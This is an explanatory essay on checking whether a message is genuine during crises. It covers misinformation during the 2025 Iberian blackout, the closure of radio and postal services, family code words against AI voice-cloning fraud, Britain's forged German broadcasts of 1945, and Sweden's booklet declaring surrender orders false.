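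Reputable news organisations spread the next false explanation. Around 16:00 the BBC, Sky News and CNN Portugal reported, within minutes of one another, that a "rare atmospheric phenomenon" had caused the blackout, and named REN, the Portuguese grid operator, as the source. CNN Portugal attributed the claim to an alert from the news agency Reuters. Reuters later withdrew the alert, and REN denied making the statement. A related story about "induced atmospheric vibration" appeared in The Guardian and, in Spain, in 20 Minutos and COPE, whose radio station was the third most popular in the CIS survey. Maldita.es recorded what COPE published, which does not show whether the story was read on air, but newsrooms use the same agencies for their websites and their bulletins.

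Officials added to the confusion. Portuguese minister António Leitão Amaro said that the problem had started outside Portugal and that a working group was dealing with it. Shortly afterwards, another minister, Manuel Castro Almeida, told a public television channel that a cyberattack was possible and that other countries were affected. Portugal Resident's *Report compounds criticism of government’s ‘communication’ during blackout* reports that Iscte researchers counted 25 news reports that day on the cyberattack remark and 18 on Leitão Amaro's more cautious statement. The cyberattack story also drew three times as many interactions on Facebook.

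A person who checked the WhatsApp rumour against a live broadcast could therefore have heard a real minister say something similar and been misled by an authentic broadcast. In Hawaii in 2018, every channel repeated one mistaken source, and the atmospheric story spread in much the same way. In the CIS survey, 41.5% of listeners changed stations during the day. Changing stations would have exposed an intruder at one transmitter, but not a false agency report that several newsrooms had accepted.

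Other fakes were easier to disprove, such as satellite images that appeared to show a dark Iberian Peninsula in a brightly lit Europe. According to EBU's *Fact-Check Dispatch*, the Spanish broadcaster RTVE pointed out that one image showed the Balearic Islands in darkness, although they had never lost power. By nightfall at 21:32, A Coruña had about 35% of its supply back, so its lights should have been visible. On 29 April, Telegram channels spread imitations of The Independent and France 24 that blamed the blackout on the European Union's sanctions against Russia.

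A day or two after the blackout, 26.6% of the people CIS interviewed thought somebody had caused it deliberately, for instance with a cyberattack, while 46.2% blamed an accident or a fault. The published figures don't show whether radio corrected the rumour, because they don't separate listeners from non-listeners. Since 37.9% of adults had heard no radio, all the believers could in principle come from that group. Nobody had yet ruled out an attack, either. *Great Iberian Blackout*, by Portugal Resident, reports a later survey of 2,400 people in Spain and Britain for a coalition of climate campaigners, in which more than half believed at least one false account of the cause. The most popular was that the grid depended too heavily on renewable energy. That is partly a judgement about energy policy, so the total probably exaggerates how many people were misinformed.

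### What more batteries would achieve

Spain's main response has been a plan to require more backup power for mobile networks. Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Óscar López anuncia que el Gobierno obligará a mantener la cobertura móvil* (2026) announced a decree that the government expected to approve before the end of the year. Operators would have to maintain mobile coverage for four hours without mains power. This would apply to half of the population in the first year, 65% in the second and 75% in the third. Regional control facilities would need 12 hours of backup and national ones 24. Networks that serve the 112 call centres would need alternative routes.

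Four hours of backup would have run out at about 16:30 on the day of the blackout, and the worst losses came after 21:00. If Kehoe is right about the batteries, many large masts already met or exceeded the new standard. The rule would have helped people whose masts failed in the first two hours, and it would cover most ordinary power cuts. Kehoe doubts that operators could afford long-lasting backup at most of their sites. The decree would therefore give people more time to make calls and find a radio, but in a long blackout they would still end up depending on the broadcast transmitters.

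Those transmitters are vulnerable in other ways. In 2025 RTP renewed its site at Montejunto, north of Lisbon, partly so that it could take over if the main Lisbon transmitter failed. On 28 January 2026 a storm knocked the whole structure down, and RTP had to use a weaker temporary installation until it could build a new tower.

### Newspapers near Ukraine's front line

The Iberian blackout lasted less than a day, but near the front in Ukraine, shelling can cut off power and mobile service for weeks or months, and a radio may pick up Russian stations more clearly than Ukrainian ones. Local newspapers have returned there for these reasons. Since 2022, the National Union of Journalists of Ukraine has helped some thirty papers in front-line and retaken districts resume or continue printing.

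The weekly *Obrii Iziumshchyny* started printing again soon after Russian troops left Izium in September 2022, having occupied it since that spring. *Trudova Slava* serves Orikhiv, a largely ruined town in the Zaporizhzhia region. *Vorskla* serves Velyka Pysarivka, close to the Russian border in the Sumy region. Its editor, Oleksii Pasiuha, moved the newsroom to a safer town after heavy attacks in 2024.

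Commercial presses in larger cities print most of these papers. The post office delivers them where it still operates. Elsewhere the editors drive copies in themselves, or volunteers hand them out with bread and other aid. Readers use them for practical information such as evacuation routes, the hours of aid points, and how to claim compensation for a destroyed house. They also look for news of neighbours, including who has died. A household can keep a printed notice and show it to someone else a week later, which is harder to do with something heard once on the radio.

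Subscriptions and local advertising used to pay for such papers, but most subscribers have fled and most shops have closed. Many copies are now free. The union's partners, including UNESCO with money from Japan, pay for much of the newsprint, press time and fuel. Relying on them leaves the papers vulnerable to decisions made abroad, and many Ukrainian regional newsrooms lost grants when the United States froze foreign aid in January 2025. The presses are also targets in the war, and in May 2024 a Russian missile strike killed seven people at Factor Druk in Kharkiv, one of the country's largest printing plants.

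Occupying forces have exploited the same trust in local print. In Melitopol, Russian forces detained Mykhailo Kumok, the publisher of *Melitopolski Vidomosti*, in March 2022. After the real paper had stopped printing, the occupation authorities distributed their own under its name. They did the same in the Kherson region with *Naddniprianska Pravda*, a title that dates from Soviet times. Anyone who controls a press can copy a masthead, and an ordinary newspaper has no signature or seal for readers to check. People in Melitopol could still know that the publisher had been detained or notice that familiar reporters' names were missing. Readers in Orikhiv or Velyka Pysarivka have a better safeguard, because they may know the editor or the volunteer who brings the paper.

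### Why governments are closing the old channels

People who listened to the radio in April 2025 relied on equipment that people already had. Half of Spanish adults owned a battery radio, and almost everybody else who listened had to find a set, a car radio or a neighbour who had one. Few people need such equipment on ordinary days, so broadcasters, postal companies and governments have been closing the services that support it.

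Broadcasters have cut long wave the most. One powerful transmitter can cover most of a country, but it uses a great deal of electricity and few people still own a receiver for it. Radio France closed its long-wave service at the end of 2016 to save about €6 million a year. Ireland's RTÉ followed in April 2023 and Denmark's public broadcaster at the end of that year. The BBC stopped making separate programmes for Radio 4's long-wave audience in 2024 as a step towards closure. The French saving came to about nine cents a year per inhabitant, which is cheap for an emergency backup. But the backup only helps people who have a working receiver, and the case for closure rests on how few of them are left.

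FM is harder to switch off because so many people have receivers. Norway ended national FM broadcasts in 2017 and moved the main stations to digital radio (DAB), though many local stations stayed on FM. The government had calculated that an FM channel cost eight times as much to transmit as a digital one, and that broadcasters would save more than 200 million kroner a year, about 38 kroner per Norwegian. Switzerland's public broadcaster switched off FM at the end of 2024, arguing that fewer than one in ten listeners used only FM. It then lost many listeners to private stations still on FM, and in 2025 the Swiss parliament backed keeping FM beyond the planned end date of 2026. Flanders, in Belgium, has also delayed its switch-off.

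Digital radio also works in a blackout if the transmitters have generators, according to WorldDAB's *Power cuts show radio is only fast and reliable medium* (2025), which presents the views of Germany's private broadcasters. The broadcasters want the state to protect both FM and DAB as critical infrastructure. They have a commercial interest in this, but the difference between FM and DAB matters to listeners because old battery radios cannot receive DAB. If a country closed FM before people had replaced their emergency sets, many of them would be left without a working radio. Spain also plans to extend digital radio. In October 2025 RedTech reported on a draft decree that would make a national roll-out mandatory and phase in regional services. Old sets will keep working as long as FM stays on the air.

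Spain is dismantling another system that worked on the day, its copper telephone network. Copper lines carry power from the exchange to the phone, so a generator at the exchange could keep customers connected. Optical fibre carries only data, so the equipment at home stops working when the mains power fails. Ebre Digital, a local news site in Catalonia, reports that the copper network is close to disappearing.

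In the United States, the debate is over AM radio in cars. Electric motors interfere with AM reception, and several manufacturers dropped AM from their electric models. Most of the 77 stations that would carry a president's emergency message broadcast on AM, which reaches much further than FM. A bill by Senators Edward Markey and Ted Cruz would require AM radio in every new car at no extra charge. A House committee approved it by 50 votes to 1 in September 2025. Carmakers object that drivers can receive alerts in other ways, and the Center for Automotive Research estimated that shielding electric cars would cost $3.8 billion by 2030. The Iberian surveys strengthen the case for some kind of car radio, since a third of listeners used one, but they are weak evidence for AM in particular because FM would have served most of those drivers equally well.

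American public radio has lost money as well as technology. In July 2025 Congress cancelled $1.1 billion it had set aside for two years of public broadcasting. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which had distributed the money, began to wind down, and its board voted in January 2026 to dissolve it. Supporters of the cut said that the stations were politically biased and that listeners had plenty of alternatives. Most cities do, but rural Alaska has far fewer. Senator Lisa Murkowski pointed out that stations there relayed a tsunami warning the same week Congress voted. Large stations can replace federal grants with donations more easily than small ones that serve a few villages.

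Denmark has gone furthest in moving away from letters. PostNord, the state-owned operator, delivered its last letters on 30 December 2025, after more than 400 years of public letter delivery. It had carried about 1.4 billion letters in 2000 and 110 million in 2024, and it cut 1,500 jobs. The fall in volume alone made a strong case for stopping, since a postman has to walk the whole street however few letters he carries. Danes receive almost all official mail in a digital mailbox, but some people, many of them old, are exempt and depend on a private company, DAO, which now delivers letters. Letters are also one of the few ways for a bank or an agency to check that a person really receives post at the address on file, and to send a code that somebody who has taken over their phone or email cannot read.

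## Code words against cloned voices

Police forces now recommend that families agree on a code word because criminals can copy a relative's voice. The FBI advised Americans in December 2024 to choose a secret word or phrase with their families, and Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau gives similar advice, according to *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* (2026). A code word is a shared secret, which is information that only the parties know, agreed on beforehand and used later to prove identity. A family can agree on one in person, and a bank can send one to a customer by post.

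### Family calls are a small part of AI fraud

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. That is about 4% of the nearly $21 billion that people reported losing to all internet crime. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI losses. In these cases criminals use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once, or to make videos of celebrities endorsing a scheme. Businesses lost $30 million to AI-assisted messages and calls asking for payments, often in the name of a chief executive. Family-emergency calls, which the FBI calls distress scams, cost victims a little over $5 million, or roughly 0.6% of the AI total.

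The true losses are certainly higher than reported. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimated from a survey that all scams cost American adults $68 billion in 2025, more than four times what people reported to the Federal Trade Commission. Consumer Federation of America's *Testimony of Ben Winters Before U.S. Senate Committee on Aging Hearing* (2026) puts the real cost of online scams at 7 to 25 times the reported figure. Nobody knows whether the highest multiplier applies to family-emergency calls, but if it did, they would have cost about $125 million, still only a fifth of the reported AI investment losses. Some complaints may also blame AI wrongly, because victims rarely have a recording, and an accomplice sobbing on a bad line can pass for a daughter without any software.

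Complainants over 60 filed 3,143 of the AI-related complaints and lost $352 million, an average of about $112,000 each, compared with about $28,000 for everyone else. Gallup found no difference between age groups in how often people fall for scams, so older people may lose more because they have more savings, not because they are easier to fool.

A code word cannot prevent most of these losses. Someone who invests after watching a fake celebrity has never met the real one, so they have no shared secret to ask for.

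### A false kidnapping and a false meeting

One morning in May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro, a 64-year-old woman in Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He played a few seconds of what sounded like the daughter crying and apologising, then cut it off. According to Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, he ordered Del Mastro not to speak, asked whether anybody was with her, and told her to get dressed and go out. She followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. He then sent her to a grocery store to collect her daughter. When Del Mastro could not find her there, she phoned her and learned that her daughter had been at work the whole time. Del Mastro told her story on 29 July at the Senate Special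 Committee on Aging's hearing *The AI Deception Machine* (2026).

The phone call that ended the fraud would have worked just as well five hours earlier, but the caller's orders prevented it. A code word might not have helped, because it requires an exchange that the fraudster can refuse. Del Mastro never had a conversation with the supposed daughter, so she would have had to ask the kidnapper to get the word, and he could have answered with a threat.

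Jennifer DeStefano received a similar call demanding a ransom for her 15-year-old daughter. Courthouse News reports that before she could pay, she heard from her husband, who was safe with the girl. The information reached her by a route the caller did not control.

The best-known corporate case involved far more money. In 2024 a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, suspected that a request for payment was a phishing attempt. He put his doubts aside after a video call with fakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues, who looked and sounded as he remembered them. He paid HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, and discovered the fraud only when he contacted head office. That loss is nearly as large as the total American businesses reported losing to AI-assisted payment fraud in 2025.

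The fraudsters were behind both the written message and the video call, so the call only resembled an out-of-band check. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) therefore recommends checking only through a contact the employee had already stored, never through a number or link that came with the request. It also recommends that two people approve any payment above a set amount, each verifying it separately. This matters because a second approver who had just joined the Arup call would have seen the same fakes.

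### What a shared secret proves

Voice-cloning software works from recordings. Arshad cites a test by the security company McAfee in which three seconds of speech were enough for an 85% match. The software can make the voice say any sentence, but a criminal has to supply the words. If two people agreed on a code word face to face and never typed it or said it online, the criminal cannot find it in the recordings or anywhere else. The experiments with cloned voices found that listeners are poor judges of whether a voice is real, but anyone who knows the code word can tell whether a caller has given it correctly.

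A code word's security depends on how the family agreed on it. People in the same room can recognise each other directly, and a later phone call relies on that recognition much as a browser relies on a key already in its store. If the family picks the word in a group chat, anyone who has broken into one relative's account can read it.

Even a correct code word shows only who is speaking. A grandson who knows it may still be lying about why he needs the money. A kidnapper could also force a hostage to say it, and her family would know the voice was hers but not whether she was free. Families could agree on a second word that means "someone is making me say this", though they would have to remember both.

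If a family draws its code word at random from a list of 2,000 common words, a caller who knows the list but not the word has one chance in 2,000 of guessing it on the first try. That would be too weak for a website password, because software could try the whole list in moments, but a caller gets perhaps one or two attempts before the listener hangs up. A gang that called 2,000 such families and guessed once with each would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one right. With two random words, the chance on a single guess falls to one in four million.

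Most families don't pick code words at random. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, warns against birthdays and pet names, which a criminal may find on social media. A prepared caller might try a dog's name first, and a longer list of possible words then doesn't make a correct guess less likely.

A code word also stops protecting the family once anyone says it to a fraudster. He could ring the daughter in her mother's cloned voice, claim to have had a strange call, and ask for a reminder of the word. If she gives it, his chance of deceiving the mother on the next call rises from one in 2,000 to near certainty. The daughter can prevent this by saying the word only on calls she dialled herself, to a number she already knew. If she does give it to a fraudster, the family needs a new word, and should agree on it in person.

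### Questions, lists and rotating codes

Some families prefer a question and answer. If the question is secret too, both people show that they know the secret, one by asking it and the other by answering. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) calls such secrets relational passwords and describes how hard they are to choose. The memories easiest to recall are often ones outsiders can discover. A first school, a mother's maiden name or the destination of last summer's holiday may be in public records, in leaked data or on Instagram. A small incident that nobody photographed is safer, but casual acquaintances may not share one.

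A family can leak the answer to its security question as soon as it sets the question. In Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*, an editor said she had suggested a question only her family could answer, and a relative immediately typed the answer into the group chat. The family then listed other memories and private jokes, some of which she did not recognize.

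A question whose answer can be looked up can still defeat a careless criminal. In *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025), one woman in a focus group recalled a caller who addressed her as grandma. She told him she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up. Her question worked because he hadn't looked up the family's names, which is a less safe assumption now that software can easily gather such details.

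A one-time list deals with the problem of overheard answers. Two people each keep a copy of, say, twenty words, use the next word at every check and cross it off. A word that a fraudster overhears is then useless. German banks used the same idea for online payments, giving customers printed lists of transaction numbers. Criminals responded by setting up fake bank pages to collect an unused number, which they used before the customer could. European payment rules ended the use of these lists in September 2019. A family list would have the same weakness, and a relative who has been robbed or arrested is unlikely to have it with her.

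An authenticator app can generate a new code every 30 seconds. *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* describes a blogger's proposal for a family to scan one QR code containing a secret key. Each phone then combines the key with the current time to compute the same six digits, without a connection. On a call, one person reads the first three digits and the other replies with the last three. An editor at Scientific American does this with his brother. A caller has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing three digits, slightly better than his chance of guessing a random word, but any code he overhears soon expires.

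A fraudster with two phones could defeat this method by asking the daughter for her three digits while the mother waits on the other line, then repeating them within the half-minute. Anyone who gets hold of one unlocked phone can compute every later code. The method also fails when a relative has lost her phone and calls from a stranger's, because she cannot produce the digits. This is a common emergency, and fraudsters often claim to be in it.

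Engineers can automate the exchange so that nobody has to read anything aloud. *CallShield* (2026) checks callers over the call's audio. One device sends a fresh random challenge, and the other computes a reply from the challenge and a secret key that both devices hold. Replies recorded on earlier calls are useless because each challenge is different. The check doesn't use the voice, so even a perfect clone doesn't help an attacker. However, both sides need the software, and people rely on a device instead of their own memory.

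The advantage of a fixed word over these methods is that everybody can use it, including people who are blind or have no smartphone. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of how blind and low-vision people prove their identity to government services, mentions a participant whose family adopted code words after fake emergency calls reached older people she knew. The family did this without help or instructions from any institution.

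### Hanging up and calling back

The simplest check is to hang up and call the relative, bank or office on a number already known, which requires no shared secret. ConsumerAffairs describes this as checking the claim instead of trying to judge the voice. It also works when the caller claims to be a bank employee or government official, with whom nobody shares a code word. It could also prevent much of the fraud that involves no cloning. American businesses reported losing just over $3 billion in 2025 to fraudulent payment requests, and only about 1% of that was in complaints that mentioned AI.

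The person must dial the number herself, because the caller ID on her screen is easy to fake. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) reported ten phone-phishing experiments on 3,000 people at a university who did not know they were taking part. A fake caller ID significantly raised the number who gave away personal information.

Calling back can also go wrong. On some British landlines, the line used to stay open until the original caller hung up, so fraudsters stayed on, played a dialling tone, and then answered as the bank. Telephone companies have since shortened the time the line stays open. Criminals can also persuade a mobile company to move a person's number to a SIM card they control, and then receive that person's calls. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, with losses of $17 million, so they are rare but expensive for the victims.

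A common problem is that the relative does not answer. Her phone may be off, and someone who expects bad news will take her silence as confirmation. A good fallback is to call someone else who would know. One participant in the focus groups said she would ask the caller who else in the family knew about the emergency and then ring that person. If a caller fails to give the code word, calling someone else is also better than refusing to help, because a real daughter may be too frightened to remember it.

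### Why a thousand people cannot share secrets in pairs

Five relatives can use one shared code word. If they wanted a separate secret for each pair, so that a leak between two of them did not affect the others, they would need ten, because each person shares a secret with four others and each secret belongs to two people. For *n* people the number is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. A company with 1,000 employees would need 499,500 secrets, and each employee would have to remember 999.

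A single code word does not work for a whole company, because it fails if any one person reveals it. If each person had a 0.1% chance of revealing the word in a given year, a family of five would have a 99.5% chance of keeping it secret, but a company of 1,000 would have only a 37% chance. Any employee could also use the word to impersonate another.

Companies therefore do better with a staff directory, which needs only one trusted phone number per person. Digital signatures save effort in the same way because each person needs only one secret key and one public key, however many people check their signatures. But somebody has to protect the directory. If an intruder replaces the finance director's number with their own, everyone who calls back will reach the intruder.

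Small teams within a company can still use code words. The National Cybersecurity Alliance suggests them for colleagues who handle payments and advises against using the same word in more than one group.

### Whether people would use the word

The experiment in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) comes closest to a real attack. The researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair let them clone their voice, and the other received a scam call in that voice that appeared to come from that person's number. The participants found the calls highly persuasive, particularly when the story was a family emergency. The only immediate defence that the callers or the people who answered could think of was a code word that criminals would struggle to work out.

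The experiment is good evidence that such a call can deceive someone who knows the real voice well, but 14 participants are too few to estimate how often the calls would succeed. The researchers interviewed the participants about what might help but did not test code words, so the evidence for them is weak.

*AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* reports a separate experiment on how willing people said they were to comply with different scam calls. A cloned voice posing as a sister in distress had the highest rate, at 36.1%, compared with 32.6% for a human voice asking for donations and 24.1% for a human voice playing a grandmother. These figures include people who were unsure as well as those who said yes. Participants would probably behave differently with their own money and a sister they recognised, though it is hard to say whether they would comply more or less often.

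LaRubbio and colleagues held six focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 at one independent living facility in the northeastern United States. Many said they had already agreed on code words with their families. But the participants lived together and had volunteered to discuss scams, so they may be better prepared than most. No household survey appears to give a reliable national figure for how many families have agreed on code words.

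Participants thought the words offered strong protection, but LaRubbio and colleagues point out that a person must first suspect the call. Better clones make suspicion less likely. DeStefano made the same point to the Senate in 2023 when she asked how often anyone stops a loved one in despair to check who they are, and answered "more than likely, never". Hany Farid, a co-author of the voice-cloning experiment in which most listeners accepted the clones, likes code words because they are simple and hard to get round if people have the presence of mind to ask. He and his wife quiz each other occasionally, because a word they almost never use is easy to forget.

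Practice might also make asking for the word less awkward. If a family asks for it on every request for money, however calm, nobody has to notice that something is wrong. This takes a few seconds each time and some patience. Ignoring all unknown callers is a stricter habit with a bigger drawback. Some people in the focus groups had followed that advice and missed urgent medical messages.

Japan has campaigned the longest against this kind of fraud. Callers there began posing as sons in the early 2000s, opening with "ore, ore" ("it's me, it's me") and often blaming a cold for the unfamiliar voice. Police have urged families to agree on a password, to call back on the old number when a son claims to have a new one, and to let an answering machine pick up landline calls. According to the National Police Agency, losses to this and related frauds fell from about ¥57 billion in 2014 to ¥28 billion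 in 2021, then rose to a record of about ¥72 billion in 2024. Callers posing as police officers caused much of the increase. These totals cover many kinds of fraud and reflect many countermeasures, so they cannot show whether family passwords worked.

Japanese bank and shop staff also question customers who seem to be paying a fraudster. The police credited them with stopping about 22,000 payments in 2023, worth about ¥7 billion, while victims lost about ¥45 billion. Staff evidently stopped many small payments and missed larger ones. They can help because they are outside the phone call and can ask a question when the victim is too frightened to. At the July hearing, Paul Benda of the American Bankers Association said that an employee who knows a customer may notice that she seems frightened or coached, according to ConsumerAffairs. Del Mastro sent her money from several places over five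 hours, and nobody stopped her.

Banks can stop a fraud by checking with each other even after the customer has paid. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudster's account. The FBI had already flagged that account over a house sale in Missouri, so the receiving bank asked the Oregon bank to confirm the instructions, and the Oregon bank recalled the money.

No controlled trial appears to have tested whether code words reduce losses, perhaps partly because such a trial would need to be very large. If one household in 1,000 lost money to a false family emergency each year and a code word halved that risk, researchers would have to follow about 47,000 households with a code word and 47,000 without for a year to detect the effect reliably. Staged calls like those with the seven pairs would need far fewer people, because every participant would face the fraud.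 They would also show how many people with a code word remembered to ask for it.

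## Forged wartime orders and Sweden's printed notice

A government cannot verify its orders with a secret word, as a family can, because the enemy would learn any word shared with millions of citizens. In wartime, citizens still have to judge whether an order on the radio is real. In the last weeks of the Second World War, British broadcasters imitated German stations and gave German civilians false instructions. Sweden's partial answer is to tell every household in print, before any war, that reports of an end to resistance are false.

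### How the British imitated a German station

The British used a medium-wave transmitter called Aspidistra, at Crowborough in southern England. According to *Aspidistra*, an account by the British government agency FCDO Services, its power was 600 kilowatts, when most transmitters had between 25 and 150. Engineers could also change its frequency in a fraction of a second, which usually took hours.

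The British exploited a German air-raid precaution. German stations went off the air when bombers approached, so that the crews could not navigate by their signals. Many of these stations belonged to a network and carried the same programme. When one went silent, the British tuned Aspidistra to its frequency and relayed the network's programme, which they picked up from a German station that was still broadcasting. Listeners heard what seemed to be their usual station, and the British could then insert their own announcement.

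Sefton Delmer, a British journalist born in Berlin, ran the secret broadcasts for the Political Warfare Executive, the wartime propaganda agency. An online summary of his memoir, *Black Boomerang* (2019), describes announcers trained to match the rhythm and intonation of the real station. Delmer's team knew the bombers' flight plans, so it could predict which station would go silent and when.

Delmer wanted to use the method to announce a ceasefire, but his superiors refused. *The Major Developments in Political Warfare Throughout the War, 1938-1945* (Streatfield, 1949), an official history that was originally top secret, describes a similar plan called Matchbox, which included a forged announcement that Germany had asked for an armistice. The British Chiefs of Staff discussed the plan on 8 January 1945 without much enthusiasm, and the Foreign Office and Delmer's own agency disliked it. The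 Allies dropped it about two months later, after the American Chiefs of Staff objected too.

A false report of peace had already caused trouble in Berlin in October 1939. The American correspondent William Shirer heard that market women had thrown their cabbages in the air for joy at news of an armistice with Britain. Time's *Germany* reports that hundreds of people telephoned state officials, but the official denial went out only at 12:30, when the Berlin station was due back on the air anyway.

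In March 1945 the Allies settled for a smaller deception, meant to send German civilians onto the roads, where they would get in the German army's way. The British Chiefs of Staff resisted even this. They expected the trick to work two or three times at most, because the Germans could leave the threatened station on or switch off all their stations at once. The Royal Air Force also needed Aspidistra, which it had used for 15 months to stop the Germans from guiding their night fighters by broadcast. The Chiefs of Staff eventually allowed a limited number of small operations, and the first took place on 25 March.

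### What the false announcements ordered

Rowen (2003), in a paper for the New York Military Affairs Symposium, describes three of them. On 30 March, listeners to the Berlin and Hamburg stations heard that the Allies were telephoning false messages from captured towns. They were told to act on a telephoned instruction only after ringing the supposed sender to confirm it. Police now give almost the same advice to people who get suspicious calls. The advice was sound, but following it would delay real orders and further strain a telephone network that was already failing.

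On 8 April the announcers warned listeners in Hamburg and Leipzig about forged banknotes. The next evening they encouraged people to move to seven zones in central and southern Germany that were supposedly safe from bombing.

German stations responded by repeating a warning: "The enemy is broadcasting counterfeit instructions on our frequencies." They followed it with an announcement in the name of the Reich authority. The British copied the warning and put it before their own false messages, so listeners who had learned to wait for it were no better off. A forger could hear and reproduce the frequency, the announcer's manner and the official formula, so listeners could not use anything in the broadcast to tell real messages from false ones.

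Moving to another channel helped the Germans more. According to Streatfield, by 29 March they were sending instructions for civilians only over their long-wave transmitters, which Aspidistra could not imitate. Rowen notes that even the People's Receiver, the cheap set the Nazi government promoted, could pick up long wave. But people had to learn that only the long-wave instructions were genuine, and anyone who heard this on medium wave could not know who was speaking. The British kept intruding on medium-wave stations for at least another eleven days.

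A good record did not make a station safe to trust either. Delmer's team also ran a station that posed as a German forces' broadcaster, and its reports were so accurate that German commanders used them to correct their staff maps. According to the summary of his memoir, 99 reports in 100 were right, and the hundredth led units into a trap.

### What is known of the effect

Streatfield calls the operation "not unsuccessful" because it disrupted the channels that the Germans had prepared for air-raid and civilian instructions. The German countermeasures support this claim about broadcasting, but how many civilians obeyed a false order is unknown. Rowen found that the British had destroyed almost all the records at the end of the war and had dropped a plan to survey Germans in May 1945. He describes the remaining evidence as mostly anecdotal.

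On 29 March 1945, a Nazi Party official complained in a letter to a general that rumours, strengthened by enemy announcements in German transmissions, were finishing off the army's fighting spirit and the people's endurance. He wrote only four days after the first intrusion, so some officials clearly took the broadcasts seriously. But the Allies had just crossed the Rhine, and Germans had better reasons than the broadcasts to lose heart. The summary of Delmer's memoir claims that Goebbels, the propaganda minister, gave up the contest, but Delmer had an obvious interest in that version.

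### One sentence in five booklets

On the evening of the German invasion of neighbouring Norway in 1940, Vidkun Quisling, the leader of a small fascist party, declared himself head of government on Oslo radio and told Norwegians to stop resisting. The order came from a real station in a real politician's voice, but the lawful government had left the capital and was still fighting.

In 1943, neutral Sweden sent the public its first booklet on what to do in a war. The Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency's *Download or order the brochure In case of crisis or war* lists later editions in 1952, 1961, 2018 and 2024. The first three editions, titled *If War Comes*, warned readers that any message to give up resistance was false. According to *Satsning på ökad kunskap om förberedelser för kris och krig*, from the same agency (called MSB until 2026), similar information also appeared in the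 telephone directory during the Cold War. People opened the directory far more often than a booklet about war.

The 2018 edition revived the sentence after a 57-year gap, with slightly different wording. In translation it reads, "All information to the effect that resistance is to cease is false." The older wording referred to messages. The new one uses *uppgifter*, which can mean any report or piece of information, so it covers rumours and social media posts as well as announcements.

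MSB's *Om krisen eller kriget kommer* (2024) repeats the 2018 sentence word for word on page 5, right after a promise that Sweden will never give up if attacked. The English version is broader still, dismissing any suggestion to the contrary as false. A later page on psychological defence warns that foreign powers forge pictures, videos and voice recordings, and advises people to confirm information with several sources. The cover page asks readers to save the booklet.

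Försvarsdepartementet's *Presentationsbilder från pressträff den 8 oktober 2024* (2024), slides from the Swedish defence ministry, lists the war in Ukraine and the pandemic among the experiences behind the brochure's new edition. According to MSB's *Snart landar broschyren Om krisen eller kriget kommer* (2024), 5.2 million copies, enough for every household, were to go out over two weeks from 18 November 2024. People had downloaded the digital version about 55,000 times in the month or so before that, roughly one download for every hundred printed copies.

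### Why the sentence is hard to forge around

The sentence is an advance commitment, delivered to people's letterboxes in peacetime. Anyone who remembers it can use it without electricity or a network. Unlike a family's code word, it isn't secret, so an enemy gains nothing by reading it.

An enemy who copied the Swedish sentence and repeated it on the air would be helping the Swedish government, because the sentence rules out one particular message, whoever delivers it. By contrast, anybody could attach the German warning of 1945 to any message.

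Listeners therefore do not have to judge whether a voice is genuine. Suppose there is one chance in 50 that the government will really order an end to resistance during a war, and one in five that the enemy will fake such an order. If people cannot tell the fake from a real order, someone who hears the order should put the chance that it is genuine at 0.02 divided by 0.22, or about 9%. If the government means its promise, and the chance of a real order is one in 1,000, the same calculation gives about 0.5%, even though the fake is just as convincing.

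This protection covers only false claims of surrender. None of the three false announcements that Rowen describes told Germans to surrender, so a German version of the sentence would not have exposed any of them. On 5 June 2023, hackers broadcast a fake address by Vladimir Putin on radio and television stations in Russian regions near Ukraine. The voice declared martial law and told people to evacuate deeper into Russia. The Kremlin said it was a fake, but no general promise could have exposed it, because a government may need to order a real evacuation. The Swedish booklet tells people who have to evacuate to follow the authorities' instructions on Sveriges Radio P4, the public emergency channel. An enemy who imitated P4 could exploit that advice, just as the British exploited German listeners' habits.

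### If the government really does stop fighting

Wars often end in negotiation, and a lawful government may have good reasons to stop fighting. On 13 March 1940, Finns learned from a radio speech by their foreign minister, Väinö Tanner, that the war with the Soviet Union was over, on harsh terms. Anyone who applied the Swedish sentence literally would have dismissed the speech as a forgery. Sweden's constitution lets the government agree to a ceasefire without parliament's approval if delay would endanger the country. The sentence therefore cannot always be true, and people who wanted to continue the war could quote it against a legitimate ceasefire.

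Hiroo Onoda is an extreme example of someone who refused to believe that a war had ended. A Japanese lieutenant on the Philippine island of Lubang, he had been ordered in 1944 to keep fighting and never surrender. He and his companions dismissed leaflets, newspapers and letters from their families as enemy tricks, and they killed around thirty islanders after the war was over. Onoda laid down his arms in March 1974, when his former commander travelled to the island and read him an order to stop fighting.

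Civilians would rarely face anything like this. If a ceasefire is real, both armies stop shooting, and local officials and foreign governments confirm it within days. A civilian usually loses little by waiting for that confirmation, while a country that gives up because of a forged order may lose the war. The problem is harder for small units and resistance groups that have lost contact with their commanders, because people may die before these groups are convinced that a ceasefire is real.

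A government could reduce the problem by also printing how a real ceasefire would be announced. The booklet could say, for example, that a ceasefire would come only after a vote in parliament, and that officials would then confirm it face to face in each municipality. The Swedish booklet describes no such procedure. Printing one would show a forger what to imitate, and it might weaken the message to a possible attacker that Sweden will not give up. But a vote and thousands of personal visits are much harder to fake than a broadcast, so the procedure seems to have been left out more for deterrence than for fear of forgery.

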